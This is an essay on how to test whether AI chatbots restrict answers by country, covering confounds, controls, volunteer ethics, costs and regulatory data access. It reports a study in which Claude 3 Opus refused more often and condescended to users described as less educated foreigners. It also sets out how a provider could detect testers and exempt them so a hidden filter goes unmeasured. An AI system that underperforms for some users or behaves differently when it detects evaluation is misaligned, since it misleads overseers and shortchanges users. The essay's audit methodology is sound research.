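The human annotators saw no difference in restriction for 90 of the Gemini statements and 96 of the ChatGPT ones, and the few differences they saw could easily be due to chance. Only Claude's judgements show a large gap. For Gemini, the custom classifier from the twelve-country study showed a gap in the opposite direction, labelling 89% of the API's answers as moderated and 78% of the website's. For ChatGPT, it labelled 26% of the API's answers as moderated and 86% of the website's.

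It is therefore unclear how well API results represent what people see on the website.

### What the public data could settle

As published, the twelve-country results support the claim that the model, topic and language affect moderation much more than location does. They do not establish that any company filters answers by country. But the team has put its statements, scripts and labelled answers online, so other researchers could resolve several of the doubts without querying the models again.

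The simplest reanalysis would calculate the moderation rate for each model in each country. This would show Grok's overall rate and whether Claude, DeepSeek and Grok were each stricter when queried from Russia than from elsewhere. If none of them was, the mix of models would explain Russia's high average. Comparing only the eight countries where every model answered would show whether the high political rates in Germany and Brazil come from one model or several.

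Researchers could check the Gemini result using only the ten statements that the team sent from every country. In 13 languages, these give 130 pairs of answers, one from India and one from Brazil, with the same model, statement and language. If the gap between the two countries arose because the team sent different random statements from each, it would disappear in these pairs.

Suppose the gap instead stayed at about 21 points, with the classifiers flagging, for example, 40 answers only in India and 13 only in Brazil. McNemar's test would give a p-value below 0.001. But translations of the same statement are not independent, so researchers would also have to check how many of the ten statements contributed to the gap.

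They should also look at hard refusals separately, because the classifiers agreed much better on those. The study's definition of a hard refusal includes empty responses, which a poor connection can cause. DeepSeek took an average of 49.6 seconds to answer from Turkey, about twice its overall average, so it is worth checking whether empty responses were more common there. Reading the Gemini answers from India and Brazil side by side would show whether the Indian ones left out information or only added a disclaimer.

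A gap that remained after these checks would justify sending the same statements to current models repeatedly over several days, ideally from machines inside India and Brazil. *Where You Are Changes What You Get* (2026), a study of websites in five countries, used local machines because websites can recognise VPN traffic and change their behaviour.

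## Ruling out other causes of a regional difference

Suppose a chatbot refuses to write a flyer criticising President Erdogan in 90% of requests from Turkey and 10% of requests from Australia, and the gap is still there a week later. A gap that large can't be due to chance. It could come from a regional filter, but also from the language of the request, the information the chatbot has about the user, local search results, or a new version that has reached only one of the two countries. Testers can check these causes one at a time, because each would produce some result that a filter wouldn't.

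### The language of the request

Volunteers in different countries tend to ask questions in their own languages, and models answer differently in different languages wherever the user is. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) measures this effect by comparing answers in Simplified and Traditional Chinese, two scripts for one language, so a question's characters can change while its words and grammar stay the same. The researchers asked seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta about 1,147 subjects, most of them sensitive in China, and 491 ordinary nouns. They asked about each one ten times in each script.

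The answers often differed in substance. ChatGPT wrote in Simplified Chinese that there were "some tense relations" between Uyghurs and Han people, but in Traditional Chinese it wrote about camps and genocide. The team also trained a classifier to distinguish a censored Chinese encyclopedia from Chinese Wikipedia. For four of the seven models, the classifier rated significantly more of the Simplified answers than the Traditional ones as resembling censored text.

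Refusals followed the opposite pattern, with 9,835 in Traditional Chinese and 7,850 in Simplified. Most of the gap came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which refused 4,392 times in Traditional and 2,665 times in Simplified. A tester who wrote to that model in Traditional Chinese from Taipei and in Simplified Chinese from Singapore could easily have mistaken the effect of the script for a Taiwanese filter.

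The nouns show how much a model's responses vary between scripts when politics is not involved. When the team asked in Chinese, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the nouns at significantly different rates between scripts, but several models differed on the other measures. Censored training data is therefore a plausible explanation for part of the pattern, though Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove it without knowing what the companies trained on. They also conclude that a user's language, not location, predicts how closely answers resemble censored text, but they tested only differences between scripts.

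Waight, Yang and colleagues provide stronger evidence about training data in *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature in May 2026. They found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a large public training collection shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Among documents mentioning some political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. When they trained a small Llama model on 6,400 scripted articles, its Chinese answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons.

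Researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants then compared the answers in pairs, translated into one language and unlabelled. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, but for questions that were not about China they chose it only about half the time. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) gives an example from the research, in which ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy and in Chinese that it depends on the definition.

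The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its government, compared with their answers in English. Turkey was one of the 37, so a volunteer in Ankara writing in Turkish might get a more favourable account of the Turkish government than a colleague in Sydney writing in English, even if the chatbot had no regional filter.

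To rule this out, testers compare the countries within each language, as in the crossed design. The language of the answer also has to match. Ahmed and colleagues found that asking in English for an answer in Chinese reduced the differences between the scripts in most models but did not remove them.

### What the model knows about the user

A model may also respond more cautiously because of cues about who the user is. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of the time when the biography described a foreign user with little education and poor English, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B showed no such increase.

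Some of Claude's refusals looked like regional filtering. It declined to answer questions about nuclear power, weapons, anatomy and the attacks of 11 September 2001 for users described as less educated and from Iran or Russia. It told one such user that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". A list of forbidden topics is an unlikely cause, since the stated country made much less difference for highly educated users. These models are now old, and the researchers acknowledge that their user biographies were caricatures, but later work found the same kind of effect.

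In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 12B the beginnings of sentences from Wikipedia. Introducing the user as a Black man raised the refusal rate by 7.5 percentage points compared with introducing him as a white man, while introducing him as Singaporean lowered it by 1.8. Of the 1,743 responses that failed to complete the task, only 38 were open refusals. Many of the others asked for "the full prompt". These may reflect confusion rather than caution, but a test that counts soft refusals would include them.

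A user's apparent political views can also affect whether a chatbot refuses a question. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused political questions 1.6 times as often for users whose biographies suggested they were conservative as for users who seemed liberal. A volunteer's personal account may contain information about their politics, which is another reason to test with new accounts.

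The user's country is harder to remove because the service may give it to the model. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) added a country's name to prompts that had nothing to do with place, such as a request for a metaphor about time. Llama 3.1 8B mentioned the tested location in 0.04% of its answers when no country was given, and in 31.7% when both the system prompt and a user profile named the country. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the country in 3.8% of its answers when only the system prompt named it.

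These are mentions, not refusals, but they show that answers can vary by country without a content rule. Even setting the location to "Unknown" raised Llama's rate to as much as 2.86%, because the model sometimes treated the word as a place name. An "unknown" location is a poor control, so testers should compare two real countries.

The test suggested for DeepSeek isolates this effect by changing only the location given to the model. If the refusals appear when that location is Turkey, the country's name is enough to cause them, and the app may behave the same way if it passes the user's location to the model. People in Turkey still couldn't get the flyer, but testers couldn't claim that the company had made a rule against it. If the refusals don't appear, this explanation becomes less likely, though the app may describe the location in different words.

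### Local search results

A chatbot with web search may read different pages in different countries. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *Location, Location, Generation*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini 300 questions about shopping, services and public information, sending each request twice. They measured the overlap between two answers as the share of all the websites cited in either that both cited. Their index of location's effect is

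average overlap between repeated requests from one place − average overlap between requests from different places

An index of zero means location had no effect beyond the usual variation. For questions unrelated to place, such as "best robot vacuum", Gemini's index between countries was 0.23. That could mean, for example, that two requests from the same country shared 50% of their sources and two from different countries only 27%. For questions that asked for something nearby, the index was 0.43.

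Gemini used the country of the network connection to determine location and ignored coordinates supplied with the request. ChatGPT ignored the network but used a location declared by the application, down to the city. The team tested mostly small models through the companies' APIs, so the apps may behave differently.

The questions were mostly commercial, but local sources could also change political answers. A chatbot that relies mainly on Turkish newspapers when answering users in Turkey may leave out an accusation that it includes for users in London, where it draws on the British press. Legal removals can have the same effect. In the European Union, people can ask search engines to stop showing certain pages in searches for their names. A chatbot that relies on such a search engine might mention a businessman's old fraud conviction to a user in Sydney but not to one in Madrid. The law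 would have restricted the Madrid answer through the search engine, and the chatbot's provider might not know.

Testers can repeat the questions with search switched off. If the answers still differ between countries, search results can't be the whole cause. If the difference disappears, search results are probably involved, but the provider could be filtering them. OpenAI says that it blocks some results. To investigate, testers can look up the same terms in ordinary search engines from both countries and check whether a page missing from the chatbot's results appears there.

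Switching search off doesn't work for events the model has never learned about. Testers can instead paste the same news article into the conversation and ask for a summary. If the chatbot summarises the article in Sydney but refuses in Madrid, different search results did not cause the refusal.

A careless labelling system could also count requests for the user's location as evasions. ChatGPT asked for a postcode or city in reply to 63% of questions about nearby places when it had no declared location, compared with 4% when it had one.

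### Releases, experiments and updates

Companies often introduce a change in some countries before others. On 20 January 2026 OpenAI began estimating whether ChatGPT accounts belonged to people under 18, but the EU was to follow "in the coming weeks" (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* says ChatGPT uses safer settings when someone's age is uncertain. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says those settings restrict graphic violence and violent or romantic role-play, among other things.

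Until the EU release, ChatGPT could refuse to write a violent story for an adult in Chicago whose account looked like a teenager's, but would write it for an identical account in Berlin. This difference was announced and temporary, but a tester might have mistaken it for American censorship. Testers could have avoided it by verifying the age on every account where OpenAI allowed it. Release notes are worth checking before reporting a filter, and repeating the test after a release is complete can show whether the difference has gone.

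A/B tests, which are experiments on users, are harder to detect. Suppose a company gives a stricter version of its chatbot to a random 10% of accounts worldwide. With one account in Turkey and one in Australia, the chance that only the Turkish account gets the stricter version is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. If that happened, sending hundreds of requests through those two accounts would only reproduce the misleading difference. With five accounts per country, the chance that all the Turkish accounts and none of the Australian ones get the stricter version is about 6 in a million.

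An update that reaches every country at once can look like a regional difference if testers question one country before the update and another after it. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes in 29 of them. When they asked two of the providers about suspected changes, neither would give details, but one said it made changes regularly.

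Testers should send the question in rounds, at different hours over several days. In each round, software sends it from every location within about a minute, in a new random order, so an update between rounds affects all the countries equally. Varying the hours helps because some providers may route requests to a smaller model when their servers are busy, and evening in Ankara is the middle of the night in Sydney. Testers should also set the app to the same model everywhere, since a different mix of models may explain Russia's high rate in the twelve-country study.

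### Same-country comparisons

Researchers who study Google's search results faced many of these problems earlier. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2013) measured how much Google tailored its results to individual users. Each experiment included two accounts with identical settings that ran the same searches at the same moment, so any difference between their results had to be noise, for example from A/B tests.

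The team removed other sources of noise where it could. It sent all searches to the same Google address, because different data centres sometimes returned different results. It also waited 11 minutes between searches, because one search could influence another for about 10 minutes. For example, someone who searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing shop Urban Outfitters got results about shops in Hawaii. Among 200 volunteers, personalisation changed an average of 11.7% of results after accounting for noise.

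In *Location, Location, Location* (2015), Kliman-Silver, Hannak and colleagues sent every search twice at the same time from each location. They treated differences within each pair as noise, and attributed only the differences beyond that to location. For local terms such as "school" or "airport", between 18% and 34% of the results changed with location after they subtracted the noise. For politicians and controversial topics, the differences between locations were barely above the noise. Local terms also had the most noise, so testers can't assume that noise measured on one kind of question applies to another.

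Repeating a request through one chatbot account measures only the variation within that account. A same-country comparison uses separate accounts and connections in one country, so it also measures variation caused by A/B tests and faulty connections. The invented results below, given as refusals per 100 requests, show why this is useful.

| Vantage point | Result that suggests a national difference | Result that suggests a local problem |
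|---|---|---|
| Ankara | 41 | 41 |
| Izmir | 38 | 14 |
| Sydney | 12 | 12 |
| Perth | 15 | 15 |

A tester who compared only Ankara and Sydney would see the same 29-point gap in both cases. In the right-hand column, Izmir's results are similar to those from the Australian cities, so the cause is probably the Ankara account or its connection.

Even the left-hand result is only suggestive. If refusal rates at the four vantage points varied for reasons unrelated to country, any pair would be equally likely to have the two highest rates. Two of the six possible pairs are in the same country, so the rates would divide by country one time in three by chance. With four vantage points per country, a complete division would occur by chance in only 2 of 70 cases, or 2.9%.

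Chen and Koudas compared Gemini's sources within one country. The sources differed no more between New York and Los Angeles than between repeated requests from one city, which makes the differences between countries much more convincing. But a same-country comparison can't rule out causes that affect a whole country, such as its local news sources or a staged release.

### Positive controls

Finding no difference is informative only if the test could have found one. The chatbot may have ignored the VPN, or the labelling system may have missed soft refusals. Testers can check for such failures with a positive control, a known regional filter that they try to detect with the same accounts, connections and labels. Grok's announced geoblock on certain images is one candidate, though detecting it would be only weak evidence that the test can find a fact missing from a text answer.

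A simpler check is to ask something that should vary by place. Kliman-Silver and colleagues expected location to affect results for local terms the most. If a search for "bank" had returned the same results everywhere, they would have known that Google was not using the locations they supplied. They also sent searches with identical GPS coordinates from 50 computers across the United States, and 94% of the results were the same. This confirmed that Google was relying mainly on the coordinates, not the IP addresses.

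Asking a chatbot for a nearby plumber works in much the same way, but it tests only the location signal that search uses. In Chen and Koudas's study, ChatGPT's search ignored the network's location, but in the twelve-country study, OpenAI's API rejected requests from a Russian server, so another part of the service did respond to the IP address. A VPN could therefore still trigger a filter even if the chatbot doesn't suggest plumbers near the VPN's server.

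Testers can also build their own positive control, as Kumar and colleagues did when they published an app and blocked it in selected countries. One team member sets up a simple chatbot through an API and secretly adds regional rules. Some rules make the chatbot openly refuse a question, others make it leave out a fact, and some apply only half the time. The rest of the team then tests the chatbot with its usual methods. If they find 14 of 20 hidden rules, their detection rate is about 70%, although with so few rules the true rate could be roughly 50% to 85%. Listing the missed rules by type would show which kinds of filter a negative result can't exclude. This tests the team's questions, labels and statistics, but not whether a commercial provider accepts its location signals.

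### Adaptation or filtering

Some differences remain after all these checks because the correct answer depends on the country. *MAPLE* (2026), a project that trains models to take location into account, gives the example "Which agency releases census numbers?" When a question like this doesn't name a country, the model has to guess, and *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that the country whose rules it assumes can change with the language of the question.

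Suppose users in two countries ask when polling stations close, and the chatbot correctly tells one 5 p.m. and the other 6 p.m. This is adaptation, not filtering, because each user gets the information they asked for.

Suppose the first country bans publishing opinion polls in the week before a vote. A user there asks which party is ahead, and the chatbot replies that it has no recent polling data, although it gives the latest figures to users abroad. This is filtering, even if the law requires it. The false explanation also makes it undisclosed, unless the company has announced the restriction elsewhere.

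Testers can distinguish filtering from adaptation to the user's location by naming the country in the question. If they ask "When do polling stations close in Australia?", a chatbot that only adapts to location will give the same answer in Ankara as in Sydney. If a chatbot is filtering out opinion polls in a country that bans publishing them, users there still won't get the figures when they name the country.

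A single answer can also contain both legal adaptation and filtering. A chatbot may correctly tell a user that a medicine is illegal in their country but decline to explain how the drug works, although it explains this to users elsewhere. Testers should label the legal warning as adaptation and the missing explanation as filtering.

### A ladder of evidence

OONI separates anomalies from confirmed blocks. Chatbot testers need more steps between the two, because a difference can be real and repeatable without being caused by a filter. The table uses the Erdogan flyer as an example.

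| Evidence | What it looks like | What testers can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | The chatbot refuses one request from Turkey and answers the same request from Australia | The chatbot refused this request once from Turkey |
| Repeated difference | New requests over several days, from several accounts in each country, show the same gap | The chatbot refuses this request more often from Turkey than from Australia |
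| Difference tied to one location signal | The refusal rate changes when only the account's country changes | The refusals depend on the account's country |
| Filter confirmed by a technical signal | A content-filter code appears repeatedly for Turkish accounts but not for Australian ones | A filter blocks this request for Turkish accounts |
| Document or admission | A company statement, court order or leaked list describes the restriction | The company restricts this content in Turkey, for the reason the document gives |

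Gemini's answers about German politics seemed more restricted when asked from India than from Brazil, but this difference is still an anomaly because nobody has repeated the test with the same statements in both countries. Citizen Lab's 2016 tests of WeChat tied certain website blocks to the account and reached the third level.

A difference tied to one signal, such as the account's country, can still have a cause other than filtering. The country might determine which model answers, or it might be passed to the model and make it more cautious. A content-filter code rules out the model's own caution as the direct cause of a refusal, but it is evidence of regional filtering only if it varies with location. The Chinese chatbots' input blocks were the same in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, so their codes are not evidence of regional filtering. Even a code that appears in only one country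 wouldn't show whether the cause was a law, a request from officials or commercial caution.

Documents can show the reason for a regional difference. A court order, for example, shows what a company had to do, but testers still need to measure the answers to find out whether it complied or blocked more than the court required.

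## Running the tests: question lists, volunteers, cost and providers that recognise testers

A company can switch on a regional filter before an election and remove it a week later, so a one-off study can easily miss it. To catch such changes, testers would have to keep asking the same questions from the same countries, much as OONI repeatedly tests websites. They would need a good question list, a safe way to send the questions from each country, and enough money to repeat them. They would also have to prevent providers from treating their requests differently from everyone else's.

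### Building the question list

Censorship projects test more than a country's most popular websites. OONI's *Test Lists* advises contributors to read local news, look for the sites of activists and ethnic minorities, and study past cases of blocking. Past cases are worth including because a site can stay blocked after the order to block it is lifted. OONI found Vimeo and Reddit blocked in Indonesia more than two years after the authorities had lifted the bans.

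The same research can supply questions for a chatbot. Local journalists and lawyers know which events are sensitive, and court orders and takedowns on other services identify particular people and articles. If a court orders a newspaper to delete a report about a minister's finances, testers can ask the chatbot what the report alleged and use the report to judge whether the answer is complete.

Native speakers in the twelve-country study added an average of ten statements each, but the final list was uneven, with 65 political statements about Cuba and only five each about Brazil and South Africa. Many entries were opinions that testers cannot check against a list of facts, such as a complaint that America has no real freedom of religion.

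Software could help keep the list current. Tang, Alvarez and Brar (2024), in *Automatic Generation of Web Censorship Probe Lists*, started with 139,957 web addresses from existing lists, used them to generate new candidates, and tested those from eleven locations over four months. A language model could draft questions from the text of blocked pages. Local experts would still have to check the questions, since an inaccurate list can bias the results.

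Each sensitive question also needs a harmless partner of similar length and form, about the same country. A question about who was to blame for the Arden dam collapse could go with one about who designed the town's railway station. Suppose the chatbot fails to answer the sensitive questions in 45% of requests from the country and 15% from the control, while the harmless ones fail in 22% and 2%. The difference that remains after allowing for general problems, such as a bad connection, is

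(45 − 15) − (22 − 2) = 10 percentage points

Without the harmless questions, the testers would have reported a gap of 30 points.

A chatbot testing programme should repeat some questions in every round and could rotate the rest. OONI's app used to pick sites from its lists at random. According to OONI's *Building a smart URL list system*, this often missed blocked sites and made changes hard to follow, so OONI decided to prioritise some categories.

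### Whether to publish the questions

OONI's test lists are public, and both 2026 chatbot studies released their questions. Other people can therefore correct the lists and repeat the tests, but providers can also learn what to expect. Burnett and Feamster (2015), whose paper *Encore* describes a system for testing websites, assumed that a censor might let measurement traffic through while blocking other visits to the same site.

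Chatbots make this kind of evasion easier. A censor that passes a test by unblocking a listed website for everyone also ends the censorship of that site, but a chatbot provider can exempt only the exact wording of a listed question and still refuse people who phrase it differently. The provider could also train its model to answer the listed questions well without changing how it handles other questions on the topic.

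One compromise is to divide the questions at random into a public half and a secret half. Before testing, the team publishes a cryptographic hash of the secret half, a short code that stops matching if anyone alters the file. After the round, the team releases the secret questions, and outsiders can use the code to confirm that they were not chosen to fit the results. If the chatbot refuses the secret questions much more often than the public ones, and did not do so before the team published the public ones, the provider may be treating the public ones specially.

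### What volunteers risk

Home connections and long-standing local accounts give the most realistic results, but they belong to people who could get into trouble. OONI says that, to its knowledge, nobody has ever faced consequences for running its network measurement app, though a chatbot test carries different risks. OONI still warns that some countries may treat network measurement as illegal or even as espionage, and advises people to consult a local lawyer first.

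| | OONI website test | Chatbot test |
|---|---|---|
| What the volunteer sends | Automatic requests for sites on a list | A sensitive question, in words |
| What someone watching the network can learn | That the person is running OONI Probe | Usually only that the person is using a chatbot |
| What the tested service can learn | The person's IP address, and possibly that they are using OONI Probe | The question and the account that sent it |
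| What the volunteer could lose | Mainly their safety, if the authorities object | Their safety, and also their account |

A chatbot test may therefore be harder for an internet provider to notice but easier to trace through the chatbot company. Some Chinese services require a mainland phone number, which is tied to an identity card. Ablove and colleagues also found that Kimi, Baidu-Chat, Doubao and Qwen all sent usage data to servers in China, even though the tests ran from the United States. Baidu-Chat included the full text of the question in its requests to verify that the user was human.

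Asking a chatbot for something can itself be an offence. Asking for a flyer that insults the king of Thailand is an attempt to produce one, which goes further than having an app load a banned news site, since that is at most an attempt to read it. Volunteers in countries with such laws should ask only factual questions, and some questions are too dangerous to ask them to send at all.

OONI lets volunteers choose which tests to run and which sites to check. It publishes the results, including the network, the time and an approximate location, unless volunteers opt out. OONI's *User Guide* describes an "informed consent" step that explains the risks when someone first opens the app. This step became more important as the software became easier to use. *On the ethics of soliciting measurements and informed consent*, a message from an early Tor mailing list debate about OONI, argues that the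 difficulty of installing the software had served as a "proxy for informed consent".

ICLab used a more formal process for its volunteers. According to *Ethics of Censorship Measurement*, another mailing-list message, the project needed an ethics board's approval before it could run measurements. ICLab told each volunteer about the project's aims, the possible risks and their rights.

A programme that tests chatbots should protect volunteers more than OONI's defaults do. Volunteers should see every question before the software sends it and be able to remove any of them. They should also know that the chatbot company may keep the text even after they delete the chat. The programme should publish only combined results unless a volunteer agrees to more.

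Neither of the 2026 studies put volunteers in this position. Ablove and colleagues tested only from lab computers, on university or public Wi-Fi, and ran at most one round of about 240 requests per service per day to avoid burdening the companies. Lipphardt and colleagues used VPNs and also limited their request rate. Where possible, they set their accounts so that companies would not train models on the offensive statements. An ethics board approved having the native speakers read those statements. These safeguards protected people but made the tests less realistic, since neither study used ordinary people's accounts or home connections.

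### The dispute over Encore

Encore avoided recruiting volunteers by using people who did not know they were taking part. A website owner added one line of code to a page. When someone opened the page, their browser tried to load something from a site that might be blocked, such as the site's small icon, and reported whether it loaded. By January 2015, Encore had collected 141,626 measurements from 88,260 IP addresses in 170 countries.

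The researchers began in March 2014 with more than 300 web addresses. In May, they restricted the tests to the icons of a few sites because of ethical concerns. Their published results cover only Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, which browsers often contact anyway through embedded buttons and videos. Ethics boards at Georgia Tech and Princeton declined to review the project because they did not consider it research on human subjects.

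SIGCOMM, a leading networking conference, accepted the paper but printed a statement above it. The programme committee said it endorsed neither the technique nor the experiments. It wanted future guidelines to rule out experiments that expose users to an "appreciable risk of substantial harm absent informed consent". According to Narayanan and Zevenbergen's *No Encore for Encore?*, the committee's reasons were that users had not intended to make the requests, that some lived under governments that might punish them without due process, and that most people affected by censorship would probably have refused to take part.

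Burnett and Feamster replied that explaining such a technical system to web users in many languages was impractical. They also argued that consent does not reduce the danger to users and may increase it, because a person who has agreed to a test can no longer plausibly deny knowing about it. Narayanan and Zevenbergen thought the project had significant benefits and that researchers could reduce its potential harms. But they also thought it should have been more transparent.

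The argument about deniability is somewhat convincing for an icon that loads in the background, but much less so for a question about a banned protest in someone's own chat history. Browser security rules would also normally stop an unrelated web page from reading a chatbot's reply, so testers would need something more intrusive, such as a browser extension. A programme that sends questions from people's accounts therefore needs their explicit consent, even if that leaves it with far fewer vantage points than Encore had.

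### What repetition would cost

Lipphardt and colleagues spent 5,104 euros on the twelve-country study, in which they sent each request once. The table shows the estimated cost of sending each request to the commercial models ten times, assuming that costs rise in proportion to the number of answers and that the team does not repeat the tests of downloaded models.

| Expense | Actual cost (euros) | With ten requests per item (euros) |
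|---|---|---|
| APIs of the tested models | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| APIs of the models that labelled answers | 520 | up to 5,200 |
| VPNs | 100 | at least 100 |
| Servers during data collection | 3,015 | 3,015 |
| Servers during labelling | 469 | up to 4,690 |

The API bill would rise from 1,520 euros to as much as 15,200. The labelling figures are upper limits because the original costs included answers from the downloaded models. Most of the study's money went on electricity and cooling for its own servers, which a programme testing only for regional differences would mostly not need.

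Time could be a bigger problem than money. At the study's pace, ten times as many requests would take two and a half years instead of three months, and the companies would have replaced the models by then. The team could send more requests in parallel, but only within the companies' limits.

Screening makes the task much smaller. The team paid about 100 euros for 75,364 answers from DeepSeek's API, or about 0.13 cents each. At that price, the 8,600 requests in the two-stage test of 1,000 questions in two countries would cost about 11 euros before labelling.

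Consumer apps don't charge for each request, but they limit the number of questions per account, so testers need more accounts. Five accounts in each of 12 countries, at an assumed 20 euros a month, would cost 1,200 euros a month. The largest expense would probably be paying people to maintain the question list, support volunteers and label answers in a dozen languages. The study's 5,104 euros did not include salaries.

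### How a provider could recognise testers

Test traffic looks unusual because it often comes from data-centre addresses and new accounts, and it repeats the same wording at regular intervals. The accounts ask about massacres and corruption but not about everyday subjects such as recipes. A provider could notice 20 identical requests from each of several countries even if the question list were unpublished.

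If a provider wanted to hide a filter, it could switch it off for suspected testers. Suppose the filter creates a true gap of 80 percentage points between two countries, and the provider recognises a share r of the test requests and exempts them. The measured gap is then

(1 − r) × 80 points

The measured gap shrinks to 20 points if the provider recognises three quarters of the requests, and to zero if it recognises all of them. Neither 2026 study reports any sign that a provider did this.

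Ordinary defences against bots are a more likely problem, and they can make results differ between countries even where no filter exists. A company may give suspicious accounts more errors or stricter safety settings. If the testers' Turkish addresses look more suspicious than their Australian ones, Turkey will appear to have more filtering. The harmless questions can reveal defences that affect every request, but they can't reveal that a provider is deliberately exempting testers from a filter.

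Testers can make their traffic less distinctive by typing at a human pace, as Ablove and colleagues' program did. They can also spread requests over many accounts and use several wordings of each question, as long as every country gets the same wordings. To check whether this works, a few consenting volunteers can send the same questions from their everyday accounts. If a chatbot refuses 60% of their requests but only 10% of those from test accounts in the same country, it may be treating the test accounts differently. Memories and personal settings in the everyday accounts could also explain the difference, so testers would have to rule those out.

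### Donated conversations

Researchers could also avoid recognition by asking ordinary users to export and donate their existing chat histories. The provider could not have treated these users as testers, because nobody was testing when they asked their questions. Narayanan and Zevenbergen describe a similar advantage of Encore, which was hard for censors to detect and disable because it used ordinary people's browsers.

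Donated conversations have their own biases. Suppose a chatbot refuses 10% of political questions in every country, but people in Turkey are three times as likely to donate a conversation that contains a refusal as one that doesn't. Refusals will make up 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%, of the Turkish donations. If donors elsewhere give both kinds equally often, the data will show a 15-point gap in refusal rates even though the chatbot refuses equally often everywhere.

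People can also bias the data in the other direction, since those who fear surveillance may never ask the questions that a filter would block, or may delete those chats before donating. Few users will ask the same question in the same words, and an exported history may not include an answer that the chatbot removed from the screen. Donations are therefore more useful for finding questions to test than for comparing refusal rates. If several donors in one country report refusals on the same subject, testers can write a standard question about it and send it from many places.

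### Terms of service and legal protection

Testing can break a provider's rules. OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024, for example, forbade users from automatically extracting output or bypassing rate limits and other restrictions. A testing programme that sends scripted questions through the consumer app could lose its accounts and its ability to compare results over time. Volunteers could lose personal accounts they depend on, including their email if the same company provides both.

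*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their products in good faith. The promise would be voluntary, so it would protect testers only from companies that made it, and it would not protect a volunteer from a government.

Such protection could undermine regional testing if researchers have to register their accounts in advance, because the provider would then know which requests are tests. A better arrangement would let testers stay anonymous unless the company suspended them, with an independent body deciding whether their work qualified for protection.

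### Data access in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act offers a different route because it can require companies to hand over data. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", making it the first generative AI service under the Act's strictest rules. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that ChatGPT's search function, with 159.1 million users, now faces duties that include risk assessments, independent audits and data access. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*, so these duties were not yet in force in early December 2026.

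Article 40 of the Act lets researchers approved by a national regulator request internal data to study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to freedom of expression. They could ask how often ChatGPT withheld search results in each member state and under which rule. The Act also gives researchers access to a service's public data, but this is less useful for a chatbot because most conversations are private.

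It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that it covers the part that retrieves information but not "the part that talks". If so, researchers could request data about pages missing from ChatGPT's search results but perhaps not about refusals that involved no search. The Commission's reasoning may support a broader reading. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that responds to users' prompts, "including by searching the web". Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many such questions to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service. Even a broad reading would help mainly with comparisons between EU countries, such as Hungary and Austria, and not with comparisons involving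 Turkey or India.

### What an inspector could see

An inspector with access to a provider's systems could answer questions that outside testers can only approach indirectly. The inspector could read the list of rules for each country, including rules on subjects no tester had thought to ask about. They could also learn from the logs how often the provider had applied each rule to real users' questions, and might learn from internal messages why the company had introduced it.

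An inspector could also run a more controlled experiment on a copy of the system. They could send the same request twice, keeping the model, search results and random choices the same and changing only the country. If the answers differed, the country must have caused the difference. Outside testers need many requests and several accounts to reach a weaker version of that conclusion.

Inspection would also make a negative result more convincing. Outsiders who find no difference between countries can conclude only that their questions did not reveal a filter. An inspector can check whether any country-specific rules exist and whether the provider exempted the programme's test accounts from them.

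An inspector who reviews a company's filtering rules depends on the company to show the right systems, and the rules may change the next day. If a model has learned in training to be more cautious when it sees a country's name, that behaviour would not appear on any list of rules. Outside tests are still necessary to check whether users receive the answers that the company's records describe.
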